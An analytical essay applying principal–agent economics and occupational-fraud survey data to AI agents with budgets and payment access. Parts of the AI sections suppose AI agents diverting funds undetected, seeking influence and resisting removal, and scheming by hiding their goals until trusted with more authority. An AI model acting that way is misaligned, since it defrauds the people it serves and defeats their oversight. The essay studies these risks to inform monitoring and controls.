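# What employee fraud and agency slack show about diversion by trusted agents, human and AI

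## Delegated authority, slack and diversion

In a principal–agent relationship, one party (the principal) entrusts a task or resource to another (the agent), who acts on the principal's behalf. For example, a company, as principal, might employ a purchasing manager, as its agent, to buy parts and services for one factory. She spends about $400,000 a month and can approve any invoice up to $10,000 on her own signature, while larger invoices also need the finance director's. Her discretion is the set of decisions she may make without prior approval, such as which supplier to use, what price to accept and whether the goods arrived in order.

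The company delegates because it does not want to check every box of bolts, so it cannot see everything she does. *Agency Theory* (Zhang and Papagiannidis, 2025) traces the resulting trouble to three conditions: the agent knows more about her own actions than the principal does, the two want partly different things, and no contract can specify every relevant act in advance. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with a much older version of this worry, a passage in which Adam Smith doubts that company directors will watch over other people's money as anxiously as partners watch over their own.

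Jensen and Meckling divide the cost of delegation into three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring, which for them includes budget limits and operating rules as well as observation. The agent may spend resources on bonding, meaning guarantees that she will not harm the principal or will compensate him if she does. Despite both, her decisions still diverge somewhat from the principal's interest, and they call the money value of that divergence the residual loss. They add in a note that such divergence occurs at every level of an organisation. A chief executive can use some of the resources he controls to suit his own preferences, and so can the people below him, whom he cannot supervise perfectly either.

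Slack is broader than residual loss. It is the gap between what the principal's resources could achieve and what the agent delivers, whatever the cause. Diversion, one part of slack, is the deliberate use of entrusted resources for an end the principal did not authorise. Because the principal cannot observe or verify everything, the agent can gain more than the least she would accept for the work, and this excess is an agency rent. A manager may collect a rent through diversion or through undemanding work at good pay. Slack can also exist without a rent, as when a warehouse is full of unusable parts that benefit nobody.

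A company should not necessarily aim for zero slack. Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000) contrast the view that slack benefits self-interested managers at the firm's expense with an older view, from the organisation theorists Cyert and March, that spare resources support innovation. Monitoring also costs money, so a company that spends $100,000 on controls to save $20,000 of slack loses $80,000 overall.

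### Four kinds of slack

Suppose the factory paid $50,000 more for its parts last year than a diligent and disinterested buyer would have paid. The manager could have caused the same overspend in any of four ways. She may have approved invoices from her own shell company, which is theft. She may have chosen, among the approved suppliers, the one that takes her to the races, which is self-serving but within the rules. She may not have bothered to collect competing quotes, which is low effort. Or she may have collected quotes, thought hard and misjudged the market, which is honest waste.

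Theft is always diversion. An employee's self-serving choice within the rules is also diversion if she knows that the purpose is her own and the company has not agreed to it. A perk that the company knows about and tolerates is closer to pay. Low effort and honest waste are not diversion.

Official definitions use slightly different categories. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, distinguishes fraud, abuse and waste. Its *Federal Internal Control Standards* defines fraud as obtaining something of value through willful misrepresentation, abuse as behaviour that a prudent person would find deficient or improper in the circumstances, and waste as careless, extravagant or purposeless spending. GAO has no separate term for low effort, which would count as abuse or waste depending on who was judging. It also leaves courts and other adjudicators to determine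 whether fraud occurred, so a count of fraud in this strict sense omits every case that never reached one.

Occupational fraud is also narrower than diversion because it involves personal enrichment. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which publishes the largest recurring survey of such cases, defines it in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) as the use of one's occupation for personal enrichment through deliberate misuse of the employer's resources. A manager who quietly sends company money to a charity she admires has diverted it, but it is debatable whether she has enriched herself.

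The boundaries are poor in places, and real cases sit on them.

GAO's *Understanding Abuse of Federal Resources* gives an example that falls between theft and self-serving choice: an agency lets an employee drive a government car to and from work. Taking the car on holiday is plainly abuse. Stopping for dinner on the way home is harder to classify, and GAO suggests that the agency settle such cases with a clearer rule, for instance that an errand no more than a mile out of the way is acceptable. The principal therefore partly chooses where the line falls, and the same detour can be misuse in one agency and permitted in another.

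Overtime makes self-serving choice hard to distinguish from low effort. A clerk who dawdles through the day and then finishes the work on paid overtime has been idle and has also raised his own pay. GAO cites an inspector general's finding that potential abuse of overtime in one division of the Department of Veterans Affairs cost as much as $23.8 million over two fiscal years. Such a total cannot show whether employees invented the need for extra hours or let it arise.

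GAO's *Understanding Waste in Federal Programs* (2024) describes an agency that spent more than $35 million over several years on software fines and unused licences because it knew too little about what it had already bought and how often anyone used it. This may have been low effort, if staff could have found out in an afternoon but did not care to, or honest waste, if the inventory system made it impossible. GAO treats the case as mismanagement of assets, which is compatible with either explanation.

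Theft and waste can overlap. The same document lists as waste some cases in which senior officials bypassed competitive hiring and appointed people, including a relative, without proper regard for their qualifications. Many readers would call appointing a relative self-serving, or worse. Which label fits depends on what the officials knew and intended, and auditors seldom have good evidence of that.

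This affects what a statistic can measure. Leakage, the share of money that does not reach its intended purpose, includes losses from both theft and incompetence. GAO's category of improper payments is broader still because it includes payments in the wrong amount, even underpayments, and payments that merely lack documentation. Every fraudulent payment is improper, but a missing receipt does not show whether money was stolen. A survey of fraud investigations is too narrow, since it counts deliberate acts but omits the low effort and waste that may have cost the same organisations more.

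### Rate, lag and expected loss

For diversion itself a small piece of accounting goes a long way. The loss rate is the amount diverted per month while a scheme runs; the ACFE calls it velocity. The detection lag is the time from the start of the diversion to its discovery by the principal. Then:

loss at discovery = loss rate × detection lag

Propensity is the probability that an agent diverts when she has the opportunity. Multiplying by it gives the loss to expect from an agent before anyone knows whether she is honest:

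expected loss = propensity × loss rate × detection lag

In an invented example, the purchasing manager approves false invoices worth $5,000 a month and the company finds out after 12 months, so the loss at discovery is $60,000. If 2 in every 100 managers in such posts would do this at some time during their employment, the expected loss per manager is 0.02 × $5,000 × 12, or $1,200. This figure is an average. With 100 such managers, the company should expect about two to take $60,000 each and the other 98 to take nothing.

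Under GAO's standards, managers should likewise weigh the likelihood of a risk separately from the magnitude of its impact, which depends on factors such as the impact's "size, pace, and duration."

The first formula holds for any scheme if the loss rate is an average. If the manager steals at a rate r(t) and the company discovers her at time T, the loss is the integral of r(t) from 0 to T, which equals the average rate times T. The formula therefore covers thieves who start small and grow bolder, but the rate in their early months is a poor predictor of the rate later on.

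More care is necessary with averages across many thieves, because the average of a product is not in general the product of the averages. Suppose there are two equally common types. One takes $2,000 a month for 6 months and the other takes $8,000 a month for 18. The average rate is $5,000 and the average lag is 12 months, which suggests $60,000, but the true average loss is $78,000 (half of $12,000 plus $144,000). Swap the lags, so that the greedy are caught early, and the true average drops to $42,000. The difference of $18,000 either way is the covariance of rate and lag:

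average loss = average rate × average lag + covariance of rate and lag

Whether larger thefts go undetected for more or less time than smaller ones is an empirical question. Large thefts ought to attract attention sooner, but senior people can both take more and fend off questions for longer.

Quicker detection may also lower propensity, because a manager who expects discovery within a month has less to gain from a scheme and more reason to fear one. It would then reduce the number of thieves as well as the damage each one does. In that case, halving the lag in the formula without changing propensity would understate the benefit.

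### Exposure and propensity

The manager in the example took $60,000. She could have taken more. Exposure is the most that an agent could divert before discovery, given her authority and the checks on it, and to find it one has to ask how quickly the company would notice thefts of different sizes. A further set of invented figures:

| Diverted per month | Months until discovery | Loss at discovery |
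|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 12 | $60,000 |
| $20,000 | 8 | $160,000 |
| $50,000 | 4 | $200,000 |
| $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 |

At $5,000 a month, the false invoices look like ordinary price movements until the yearly review of suppliers. At $100,000 a month, they use up a quarter of the factory's purchasing budget, and the finance director sees it in the first monthly accounts. An intermediate rate produces the largest total. If no other rates are open to her, her exposure is $200,000, more than three times what she took. Exposure is the maximum of r × T(r) over all the rates r that her authority permits, where T(r) is the lag at that rate.

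Her signature limit of $10,000 per invoice does not cap the total, because she can approve five or ten false invoices in a month. In this example, her exposure is limited mostly by how quickly somebody else checks the sums. A monthly ceiling on everything she may approve alone would limit r directly.

Exposure depends on the post and its controls, while propensity depends on the person in the post. GAO lists three fraud risk factors: opportunity, such as absent or ineffective controls; incentive or pressure, which supplies a motive; and attitude, the capacity to rationalise a dishonest act. Opportunity mainly affects exposure, and the other two mainly affect propensity. The separation is imperfect, since an unlocked cash box may tempt somebody who would never have picked a lock, but it is good enough to use.

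The main problem with the human record is that it omits what employees could have taken but didn't. Investigators of the purchasing manager's case will record the $60,000 she took over 12 months, but not the $200,000 she could have taken. Conscience, fear of prison or ignorance of how slowly the company checks may have kept her to $5,000 a month, or that may have been enough to pay for the better car she wanted. A discovered loss is therefore a lower bound on exposure in that post at that time, and the actual exposure may have been much higher.

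A clean record also does not establish that exposure is low. A firm with honest staff and hardly any checks can report no theft, as can a firm with dishonest staff and excellent checks, and an outsider cannot distinguish them from their accounts alone.

Opportunity also affects which employees appear in the record. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that employees in accounting and operations are well represented in the ACFE's cases because they have broad access to assets and financial records. Their numbers therefore do not show that accountants are unusually dishonest. The ACFE says that its data do not represent all occupational fraud, and schemes that nobody has discovered are missing.

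The largest losses are therefore probably a better guide to exposure than the typical case. They should come closer to the most a position permits, because the people responsible had few scruples and large wants, although their positions tend to carry unusual authority. Evidence on propensity has to come from settings where many people face the same opportunity and someone can count how many take it.

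### Why the question arises for AI agents

AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks through software tools with little step-by-step supervision, and companies have begun to give them budgets, payment accounts and computing resources. Agents' discretion over these varies widely. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a wallet that issues one-time-use cards to an agent and lets the user review and approve each spending request. If the user reviews every request, the agent has almost no discretion over payment. But Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that, under a partnership between the two companies, OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy services by themselves within limits the user defines. These services include inference, the computation that runs an AI model. Such an agent would be in much the same position as the purchasing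 manager, and computing time is among the things it could divert.

It is disputed whether AI agents would collect agency rents as employees do. A principal can still assess how much an agent could take, because that exposure depends on the agent's authority and the checks on it, not on whether the agent would take anything.

It is also unsettled who should bear the loss when an agent makes an incorrect or fraudulent payment. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, finds no clear answer in US law on whether it should be the user, the developer or the provider. Fortune (2026) reported that American Express has pledged to protect its users from erroneous transactions by agents registered with it, but the industry has yet to work out how to handle the risk.

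AI agents have handled payments for too short a time to show much about how often they divert money. Amazon Web Services made its payment service for AI agents generally available on 18 August 2026, after a preview in May, according to NCFA's *AWS AgentCore Payments Brings Spending Controls To AI Agents* (2026). The typical scheme in the ACFE's human cases ran for 12 months before anyone found it. An AI agent that began diverting money during the preview, and hid it only as well as the typical human thief, would probably still be doing so undetected.

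## What principal-agent theory predicts about how much agents take

Where records are limited, as they still are for AI agents, economists can reason from incentives. They assume an agent cares only about her own gain and ask how much she would take, given her pay, the temptations she faces and how closely someone watches her. This shows how the amount should change with pay or monitoring, but it gives a dollar figure only if someone supplies numbers for the inputs.

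### Why a principal tolerates some slack

Jensen and Meckling explain agency costs (monitoring, bonding and residual loss) with the example of a manager who at first owns his whole firm. If he buys a bigger computer than the work needs, he pays for all of it himself. If he then sells 5 per cent of the shares, a dollar of the firm's money spent on his own comfort costs him only 95 cents, so he keeps spending until the last dollar's worth of comfort is worth 95 cents to him. The smaller his share, the more he spends on himself. An employee with no shares, like the purchasing manager, bears none of the cost, so on this reasoning she would stop only when she wanted nothing more or somebody stopped her.

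Perks eventually lose their appeal, but cash does not, and Jensen and Meckling exclude it from their model in a footnote. They note that if the manager could steal money or saleable goods at a constant rate, his terms of trade would depend on the commission of the fence, the dealer who buys stolen goods. If the fence takes 30 cents in the dollar, the manager keeps 70 cents of every dollar he steals, however much he has already stolen. If he owns less than 70 per cent of the firm, he gains on each of those dollars. His tastes therefore put no limit on the total, which depends only on his exposure, meaning his authority and the checks on him.

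The firm's owners can restrict him with audits, budget limits and formal controls. Jensen and Meckling assume that each further dollar of monitoring reduces what he takes, but by less than the dollar before it. Some invented figures for the purchasing manager's company show what follows:

| Spent on monitoring per year | Slack remaining | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $10,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 |
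| $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| $30,000 | $32,000 | $62,000 |
| $40,000 | $28,000 | $68,000 |

The company should spend $20,000 on monitoring and accept $40,000 of slack, because the next $10,000 of monitoring would reduce slack by only $8,000. Jensen and Meckling object to calling the remaining slack inefficient. They argue that it is inefficient only compared with a world in which obedience costs nothing, and they liken the complaint to regretting that iron ore is not free. They allow that a critic would have a case if she could point to a workable arrangement with lower costs, though she would then have to explain why nobody had adopted it.

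The tolerable amount depends on how much checking costs. Zhang and Papagiannidis point out that agency theorists treat information as something a principal can pay to improve, so the best arrangement changes as measurement gets cheaper. If every check in the table cost half as much, the company would move down one row and tolerate $32,000 instead of $40,000.

A principal who reasons this way chooses her checks based on the loss she expects, which may be far below the possible loss. In the earlier false-invoice example, the expected loss was $1,200 per manager. Catching thieves in half the time would save $600 per manager, so a company that ignored deterrence would not pay $700 per manager to do it. Each manager would still be able to take $200,000. A company with good reason to trust its staff may be right to leave them able to take a great deal, but it will be making a serious mistake if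 it gives the same authority to agents whose propensity to steal it has misjudged.

### What it takes to keep an agent honest

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered officials who can profit by not enforcing the law. They proposed either monitoring enforcers and paying them more, so that they gain more by being honest, or giving them a share of the compensation that victims claim. The argument about pay applies to anyone in a position of trust.

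Suppose an agent earns w and could earn v in another job. She can take an amount b from her employer. If she does, her employer catches her with probability p, in which case she loses b and her job and ends up with v. She is indifferent to risk and has no other reason not to steal.

If she is honest, she gets w. If she takes the money, she gets w + b with probability 1 − p and v with probability p, which on average is:

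(1 − p)(w + b) + pv

She stays honest if her wage is at least as large:

w ≥ (1 − p)(w + b) + pv

Subtracting (1 − p)w from both sides gives:

pw ≥ (1 − p)b + pv

Subtracting pv and dividing by p gives the condition:

w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/p

The left side is her wage premium, the amount by which this job pays better than the alternative. The right side is the temptation multiplied by the odds of getting away with it. If b is $50,000 and p is one third, the odds are two to one in her favour and the premium has to be $100,000. If p is 0.9, the odds are one to nine and about $5,600 is enough. If p is 0.1, the premium has to be $450,000, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. The required premium therefore depends heavily on p, which is hard to measure because undiscovered thefts leave no record.

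The condition also determines how much discretion an employer can give an agent at a given wage. An employer who pays $20,000 above the market wage can trust this agent with temptations of up to $10,000 if p is one third, or up to $180,000 if p is 0.9.

All of these sums should cover the same period. A premium of $100,000 might mean $10,000 a year for ten years, ignoring interest, and an agent close to retirement has less of it left to lose.

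The premium is itself an agency rent, because the agent would have done the work for v. An employer can stop diversion completely and still give the agent a good deal of extra money. For a single temptation, the premium costs more than the expected loss from theft. With p at one third, an employer who pays no premium loses $50,000 two times in three, or about $33,000 on average, whereas the premium costs $100,000. The premium is always 1/p times the expected loss. Paying it for one temptation makes sense only if the theft would hurt the principal more than it helps the agent, as when an inspector accepts $50,000 to pass an unsafe bridge.

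Paying a premium for honesty is a better bargain for the employer when the agent faces temptation repeatedly. Becker and Stigler analyse a scheme in which the employer chooses a wage for each of two periods. The solution starts with the last period, when the agent needs the full premium of $100,000 because she has no later wages to protect. In the first period she needs no premium, because the $100,000 still to come is enough to keep her honest. The same is true however many earlier periods there are. A single deferred payment, such as a pension that a thief would forfeit, can therefore deter theft throughout a career. In this example, it costs less than tolerating theft if the agent would face the temptation more than three times.

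Becker and Stigler also considered having the agent post a bond, which would let the employer recover the rent. The agent would hand over $100,000 on her first day and get it back as the premium if she stayed honest, so she would collect no rent. Few purchasing managers have $100,000 to hand over, and those who do might worry that the employer would invent a theft to keep it.

Most employers do not pay clerks enormous premiums, but that doesn't necessarily mean the clerks are stealing. A legal punishment that the agent would pay f dollars to avoid lowers the necessary premium by f. With p at one third, a prison term that she would pay $100,000 to avoid removes the need for a premium. Conscience lowers the premium in much the same way. The condition gives the point at which an unscrupulous agent would steal, but not how many agents are unscrupulous. It also treats p as fixed, although a larger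 theft may be more likely to be noticed, and it relies on a premium that an agent without wages doesn't have to lose.

### Collusion between supervisor and agent

The probability p usually depends on another employee, who has his own interests. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985; journal version 1986) added a supervisor to the relationship between principal and agent. He argues that coalitions inside an organisation can considerably reduce supervisory effort and communication up the hierarchy. The principal employs the supervisor to find out things she cannot see for herself, so she can't easily tell when he has found something and kept quiet.

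Suppose the purchasing manager has taken $50,000 and has a wage premium of $100,000. If the finance director reports her, she loses both, $150,000 in total, so she would pay him up to that much to keep quiet. To outbid her, the company would have to reward him at least as much for an honest report, or threaten him with an equal loss if his silence came to light. The high wage that discourages her from stealing also increases the bribe she would offer once she had stolen. Large rewards for reports also give a supervisor reason to accuse innocent employees.

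Even partial collusion greatly raises the premium that the Becker–Stigler condition requires. Suppose the finance director would find the theft with probability 0.9, but half of all finance directors would keep quiet about it, for friendship or a small favour. The agent's chance of losing her job is then 0.45, and the premium that keeps her honest rises from about $5,600 to about $61,000. The company now gets much less deterrence from the same spending on supervision so, by the reasoning behind the monitoring table, it might sensibly buy less supervision and tolerate more slack.

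Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to include an agent who pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor. This leaves no false report to discover later, and the supervisor has no findings, as would also be the case with an honest agent. They show that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when supervision is likely to yield information at low cost.

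Preventing collusion costs the principal something even when it succeeds. According to *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004), when the supervisor in Tirole's setting is cautious, the best collusion-proof contract has to balance his incentives against his wish for a steady income. If his pay depends on what he happens to find, he bears a risk and will want compensation for it. The principal therefore has some reason to accept weaker incentives for him, just as she accepts some slack from the agent.

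### The dispute over AI agents

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued over whether any of this applies to very capable AI agents. Christiano had described a gradual loss of human control. In his scenario, AI systems get ever better at hitting measurable targets, such as profits or the number of complaints to the police, while people lose what they actually wanted. Some systems also seek influence for its own sake and become hard to remove. Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this was a story about agents failing their principals, and that it did not fit what economists had learned about such failures.

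Hanson finds it plausible that losses to agents grow roughly in proportion to activity, so that a principal who gets twice as much done through agents both gains and loses about twice as much. A principal whose agents become more capable would then end up richer, even after the agents had taken their rents. She would end up worse off only if the losses outgrew the gains. Hanson knows of no support in the literature for that happening, but he also cites no measurement of the proportional rule.

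According to Hanson, economists have found that agency problems get worse when the agent's actions are harder to see, when results are noisy, when agents are hard to replace and when they can coordinate with one another, but have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Their models typically assume that agents reason perfectly, yet the rents in them are modest. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and he suspects that the child would do better with more capable ones. He concludes that those who think AI agents are radically different must make the case for it.

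"All else equal" may not hold here, because AI agents may also differ from employees on the other items in Hanson's list. Thousands of copies of one model might coordinate more easily than a purchasing department could, which would make the problem worse, although being easy to replace would reduce it.

Christiano also objected, in the comments, that the standard models assume both the principal and the agent are perfectly rational, so they cannot show what happens when the agent reasons better. He thought most economists would represent greater intelligence as better information, and better-informed agents do impose costs. Hanson answered that only some kinds of information cause trouble, chiefly what agents know about their own ability and effort, and that he saw no reason to expect smarter agents to have much more of it. He added that some models pair a principal of limited rationality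 with a perfectly rational agent and don't find huge extra rents, and he asked for a concrete model that showed otherwise.

Christiano thought the danger to the young monarch came from neighbouring kingdoms. If one of them acquires much cleverer advisers, she has to hand over more and more decisions to her own advisers to keep up. Her advisers' discretion and exposure then grow, even if they don't take a larger share of what passes through their hands.

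Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents. He said it did not. In his view, ordinary rents make AI systems collectively richer, which gives humans a rival they did not have before. Unless a conflict followed, humans might be better off in absolute terms, much as Americans are better off for China's growth, but they would have a smaller share of influence over the future.

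Modest rents are compatible with this. Suppose AI agents handle business worth $100 billion a year and keep a constant 2 per cent of it. If they invested everything they kept at 5 per cent a year, they would hold about $133 billion after 30 years, which is more than a year's business. The example assumes that AI agents can own things and save them up. Carlier and Davidson note that some systems are switched off after each run, which limits what they can carry forward, and that AI agents will at first have owners. Hanson expects that most of the wealth could go to those owners. So the disagreement is more about who ends up holding the rents than about how large they are.

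Carlier and Davidson themselves conclude that existing models settle little in either direction. They searched extensively and consulted contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Takuro Yamashita, one of the economists they asked, said that such models are possible but that economists had mostly had no reason to build them. A reader commented that Carlier and Davidson had not described how they searched, which matters because their conclusion rests on finding so few papers.

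They also think the models' results depend sensitively on the assumptions, and that few carry over from one kind of task to another. They first wrote that agents will inevitably collect some rents, and weakened this to "could" after a commenter pointed to a standard model in which monitoring is imperfect but agents collect no rent. Becker and Stigler's bond also shows this sensitivity, since whether the agent collects a $100,000 rent or nothing depends on whether she can put up the money in advance.

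Most models also assume that a court will enforce any contract. Carlier and Davidson doubt that this assumption undermines the models, since people who could not enforce terms on AI agents would soon stop using them. But another commenter objected that people might keep using the agents if the losses were small compared with the benefits, as the principal does in Jensen and Meckling's model.

The most damaging assumption, at least for the worst scenarios, is probably that the principal knows everything the agent could do. An employer can set a wage premium to offset a $50,000 temptation only if she knows the temptation exists. Daniel Garrett, another economist consulted by Carlier and Davidson, said it is easy to write a model in which the principal overlooks a harmful action and rewards the agent for taking it. Economists have paid this result little attention because it follows so directly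 from the assumption. Garrett warned against treating this lack of attention as a finding that such a mistake cannot happen.

In the comments, Hanson disputed their claim that he took the literature as strong evidence against such high rents. He said he had argued only that the burden of argument lay with those who consider the AI case radically different. He also dismissed the complaint about assumptions as one that people could make against any theory in any field. He argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, and that if models without unawareness had failed to explain a large part of real agency problems, economists would have plenty of room to fill the gap.

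Hanson's correction is fair, although his post does use the modest rents in existing models to support his case. The remaining disagreement is narrower and concerns how much weight to give economists' failure to find a problem that few of them have looked for. If Carlier and Davidson's search was anywhere near complete, that failure should be treated as weak evidence. Proportional losses are still a reasonable starting guess, but little supports it for agents much more capable than their principals.

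Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, are more hopeful about applying the theory to AI. They study systems in which a person or an AI model, as principal, delegates subtasks to other AI models. The principal cannot see everything the subordinate models have read, cannot interpret their internal calculations and may never see their reasoning. Checking all the work may also take a person longer than doing it, which would defeat the purpose of delegating. This limits how much monitoring is worthwhile, but not how much an agent could take.

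Rauba and colleagues sort scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its principal does not share, into two established categories. If the agent already acts against the principal and hides it, the problem is moral hazard, or hidden action. If it conceals what kind of agent it is until people trust it with more, the problem is adverse selection, or hidden information. In the loss formula, an agent that is waiting for more authority has a loss rate of zero, so its record looks exactly like an honest agent's until it gets that authority. Rauba and colleagues say the analogy with hiring is loose, because it is unclear what counts as a contract with an AI model. They suggest treating the model's public release as the equivalent.

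Rauba and colleagues define agency loss as the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system actually does, but they do not measure it in any system. Their only worked example is an imaginary gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works. Hard work costs the miner $10 and raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds. Otherwise the find is worth $500. They put the smallest bonus for a good find that would make him work hard at $100, but their inputs imply $30. With a $30 bonus, working hard raises his expected bonus from $10 to $20, which covers his $10 of effort. His agency rent, the expected bonus minus the cost of his effort, is then $10 out of an expected find of $1,500. With a $100 bonus it would be about $57. The rent is small in either case because they chose a small cost of effort, and they had no data on AI agents to base a realistic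 one on.

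## Surveys of discovered fraud: losses, duration and detection

Every two years the ACFE surveys Certified Fraud Examiners, the investigators it accredits. For the 2026 edition, it asked them between July and September 2025 to describe the largest case of occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them.

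These rules leave out thefts with no identified culprit and investigations that were still open when the survey closed, which probably include some of the more complicated ones. The sample also depends on who hires examiners. A shopkeeper who dismisses a cashier over a missing $3,000 is unlikely to call one. Of the respondents, 59 per cent work in-house for one organisation, 22 per cent for professional services firms and 17 per cent for law enforcement.

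### The size of a typical loss

The median loss was $104,000. A quarter of the cases cost $22,000 or less, a quarter cost $600,000 or more, and one in five cost at least $1 million. The mean was $1,457,000, or 14 times the median, because a few very large cases raise it.

Even that mean understates the largest losses, because the ACFE first gave every case in the top 2.5 per cent the value of the case at the 97.5th percentile, partly so that readers could not identify the largest cases. It raised the bottom 2.5 per cent in the same way, which barely changes the mean. This is a reasonable way to protect victims, but it removes the figures that would come closest to measuring exposure, so those have to come from individual cases.

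Asking examiners for their largest case raises the median. An examiner who investigated five frauds reports only the largest. If her five are a random draw from all the frauds that examiners investigate, there is an even chance that the largest exceeds the 87th percentile, since 0.87⁵ is about one half. For an examiner with 20 cases, the equivalent is the 97th percentile.

The ACFE also asked how many frauds its respondents had investigated in the past two years, which allows a rough estimate of the bias. The answers were five or fewer for 41 per cent, 6 to 10 for 17 per cent, 11 to 15 for 7 per cent, 16 to 20 for 6 per cent and more than 20 for 29 per cent. Suppose that 3, 8, 13, 18 and 30 cases are typical of these groups. The survey's median then lies at the percentile u of all investigated frauds for which:

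0.41u³ + 0.17u⁸ + 0.07u¹³ + 0.06u¹⁸ + 0.29u³⁰ = 0.5

The solution is about 0.93, so only 7 investigated frauds in 100 would be as large as the survey's "typical" one. That share is probably too low, because examiners who handle dozens of cases may see mostly small ones, and some examiners may have counted frauds by outsiders. But $104,000 is very likely well above the median loss among all the frauds that examiners investigate. This bias toward large losses helps a study of exposure, because the largest losses reflect exposure best.

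### Rank and accomplices

Losses differ greatly according to who took the money and how many people took part:

| Perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Loss rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |
| One perpetrator | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
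| Two perpetrators | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

The monthly rates in the table are the median loss divided by the median duration. The ACFE must have calculated its overall rate of $9,400 a month differently, because $104,000 over 12 months is about $8,700 a month. The ACFE's *2020 Report to the Nations* divided each case's loss by its duration and used the median of the results as the overall rate. A ratio of two medians may not match any actual case, so the rates in the table are better for comparing groups than for predicting what one thief would take.

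Higher-ranking perpetrators take more each month and go undetected for longer. The median owner or executive cost the victim 9.5 times as much as the median employee, taking money at 3.3 times the rate for 2.9 times as long. Seniority therefore adds about as much to the loss through longer duration as through a higher rate. Because rate and duration rise together, multiplying their averages understates the average loss.

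Some of the executives' total may not be money they took. For financial statement fraud (deliberate misstatement of the accounts), the ACFE asks for the size of the misstatement, because the real loss is spread among shareholders, lenders and others. An executive who overstates profit by $1 million may gain only a bonus. The median of $1,000,000 and the rate of $41,700 a month for this type of fraud are therefore poor measures of diversion. It appears in 6 per cent of all cases but in 20 per cent of those from executive and upper management departments.

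The median loss also rose with time at the organisation, from $50,000 for people in their first year to $200,000 for those who had been there more than ten years. Long-serving staff know the controls better and colleagues may check them less, but they also hold more senior posts. The survey's simple comparison cannot separate these explanations.

Groups of thieves took more than lone thieves because they stole faster, not for longer. The median duration was 12 months whatever the size of the group. A lone thief took $55,000, while two people took $125,000 between them, or only slightly more per person at $62,500. Groups of three or more took up to $108,000 per person. The equal durations are weaker evidence than they seem against the theory of collusion, which suggests that a bribed supervisor should delay discovery. A lone thief taking $27,000 a month, as the larger groups did, might have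 been caught within a year, and accomplices may have made it possible to steal at that rate for so long. Groups may also take more simply because large schemes need more people.

### Billing, corruption and expenses

The purchasing manager's false invoices would count as a billing scheme, in which an employee gets the employer to pay for goods or services that are invented, overpriced or for personal use. Taking a kickback from a real supplier would instead be corruption, a category that also covers conflicts of interest and extortion. Corruption appeared in 83 per cent of the cases from purchasing departments, and billing schemes in 30 per cent.

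| Scheme | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Loss rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 45% | $150,000 | 12 months | $12,500 |
| Billing | 21% | $90,000 | 14 months | $6,400 |
| Check and payment tampering | 10% | $114,000 | 13 months | $8,800 |
| Expense reimbursement | 13% | $36,000 | 18 months | $1,900 |

These categories overlap. In 38 per cent of cases, the perpetrator combined at least two of the three main kinds of fraud (theft or misuse of assets, corruption and false accounts), so a loss that the ACFE lists under corruption may include stolen stock. Losses from corruption are also hard to measure. An examiner can add up false invoices, but to work out the loss from a kickback she has to estimate what an honest buyer would have paid.

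Of the four schemes, expense abuse takes money the most slowly and lasts the longest. The ACFE distinguishes four methods: claiming a private cost as a business one, inflating a real cost, inventing one, and claiming the same one more than once. The typical offender takes $1,900 a month, or about $90 per working day, which could be a private dinner claimed as a business one. A reviewer would struggle to spot this in the claims of anyone who travels a lot. Expense schemes appeared in 29 per cent of cases from executive and upper management departments but 5 per cent of those from customer service, presumably because customer service staff have few expenses to claim. They also appeared in 19 per cent of cases at organisations with fewer than 100 employees, against 10 per cent at larger ones.

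Many expense claims fall near the border between theft and a self-serving choice within the rules. An employee who books a more expensive hotel because she collects its loyalty points may have broken no policy, and she would not appear in the survey. The 13 per cent therefore covers only expense slack that an employer called fraud and paid somebody to investigate.

The schemes also bear on the earlier idea that exposure peaks at some intermediate rate. Losses from corruption build up at more than six times the monthly rate of losses from expense abuse. Corruption lasts only two thirds as long before it is discovered, so faster theft does seem to be caught sooner, but the total loss is still four times as large. If the typical offender had already been taking money at the most profitable rate, going faster should have brought no gain. The comparison is loose, because employees who can take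 kickbacks hold different posts from those who pad their expenses. But it gives some reason to think that many of these employees could have taken more than they did.

### How cases come to light

Tips led to the discovery of 43 per cent of the frauds, internal audit found 15 per cent and management review 13 per cent. External auditors were the first to detect only about 2 per cent, even though 83 per cent of the victims had their financial statements audited externally. The ACFE points out that such audits also have other purposes. An auditor checking whether the accounts are materially correct has little reason to notice a fraud of $1,900 a month.

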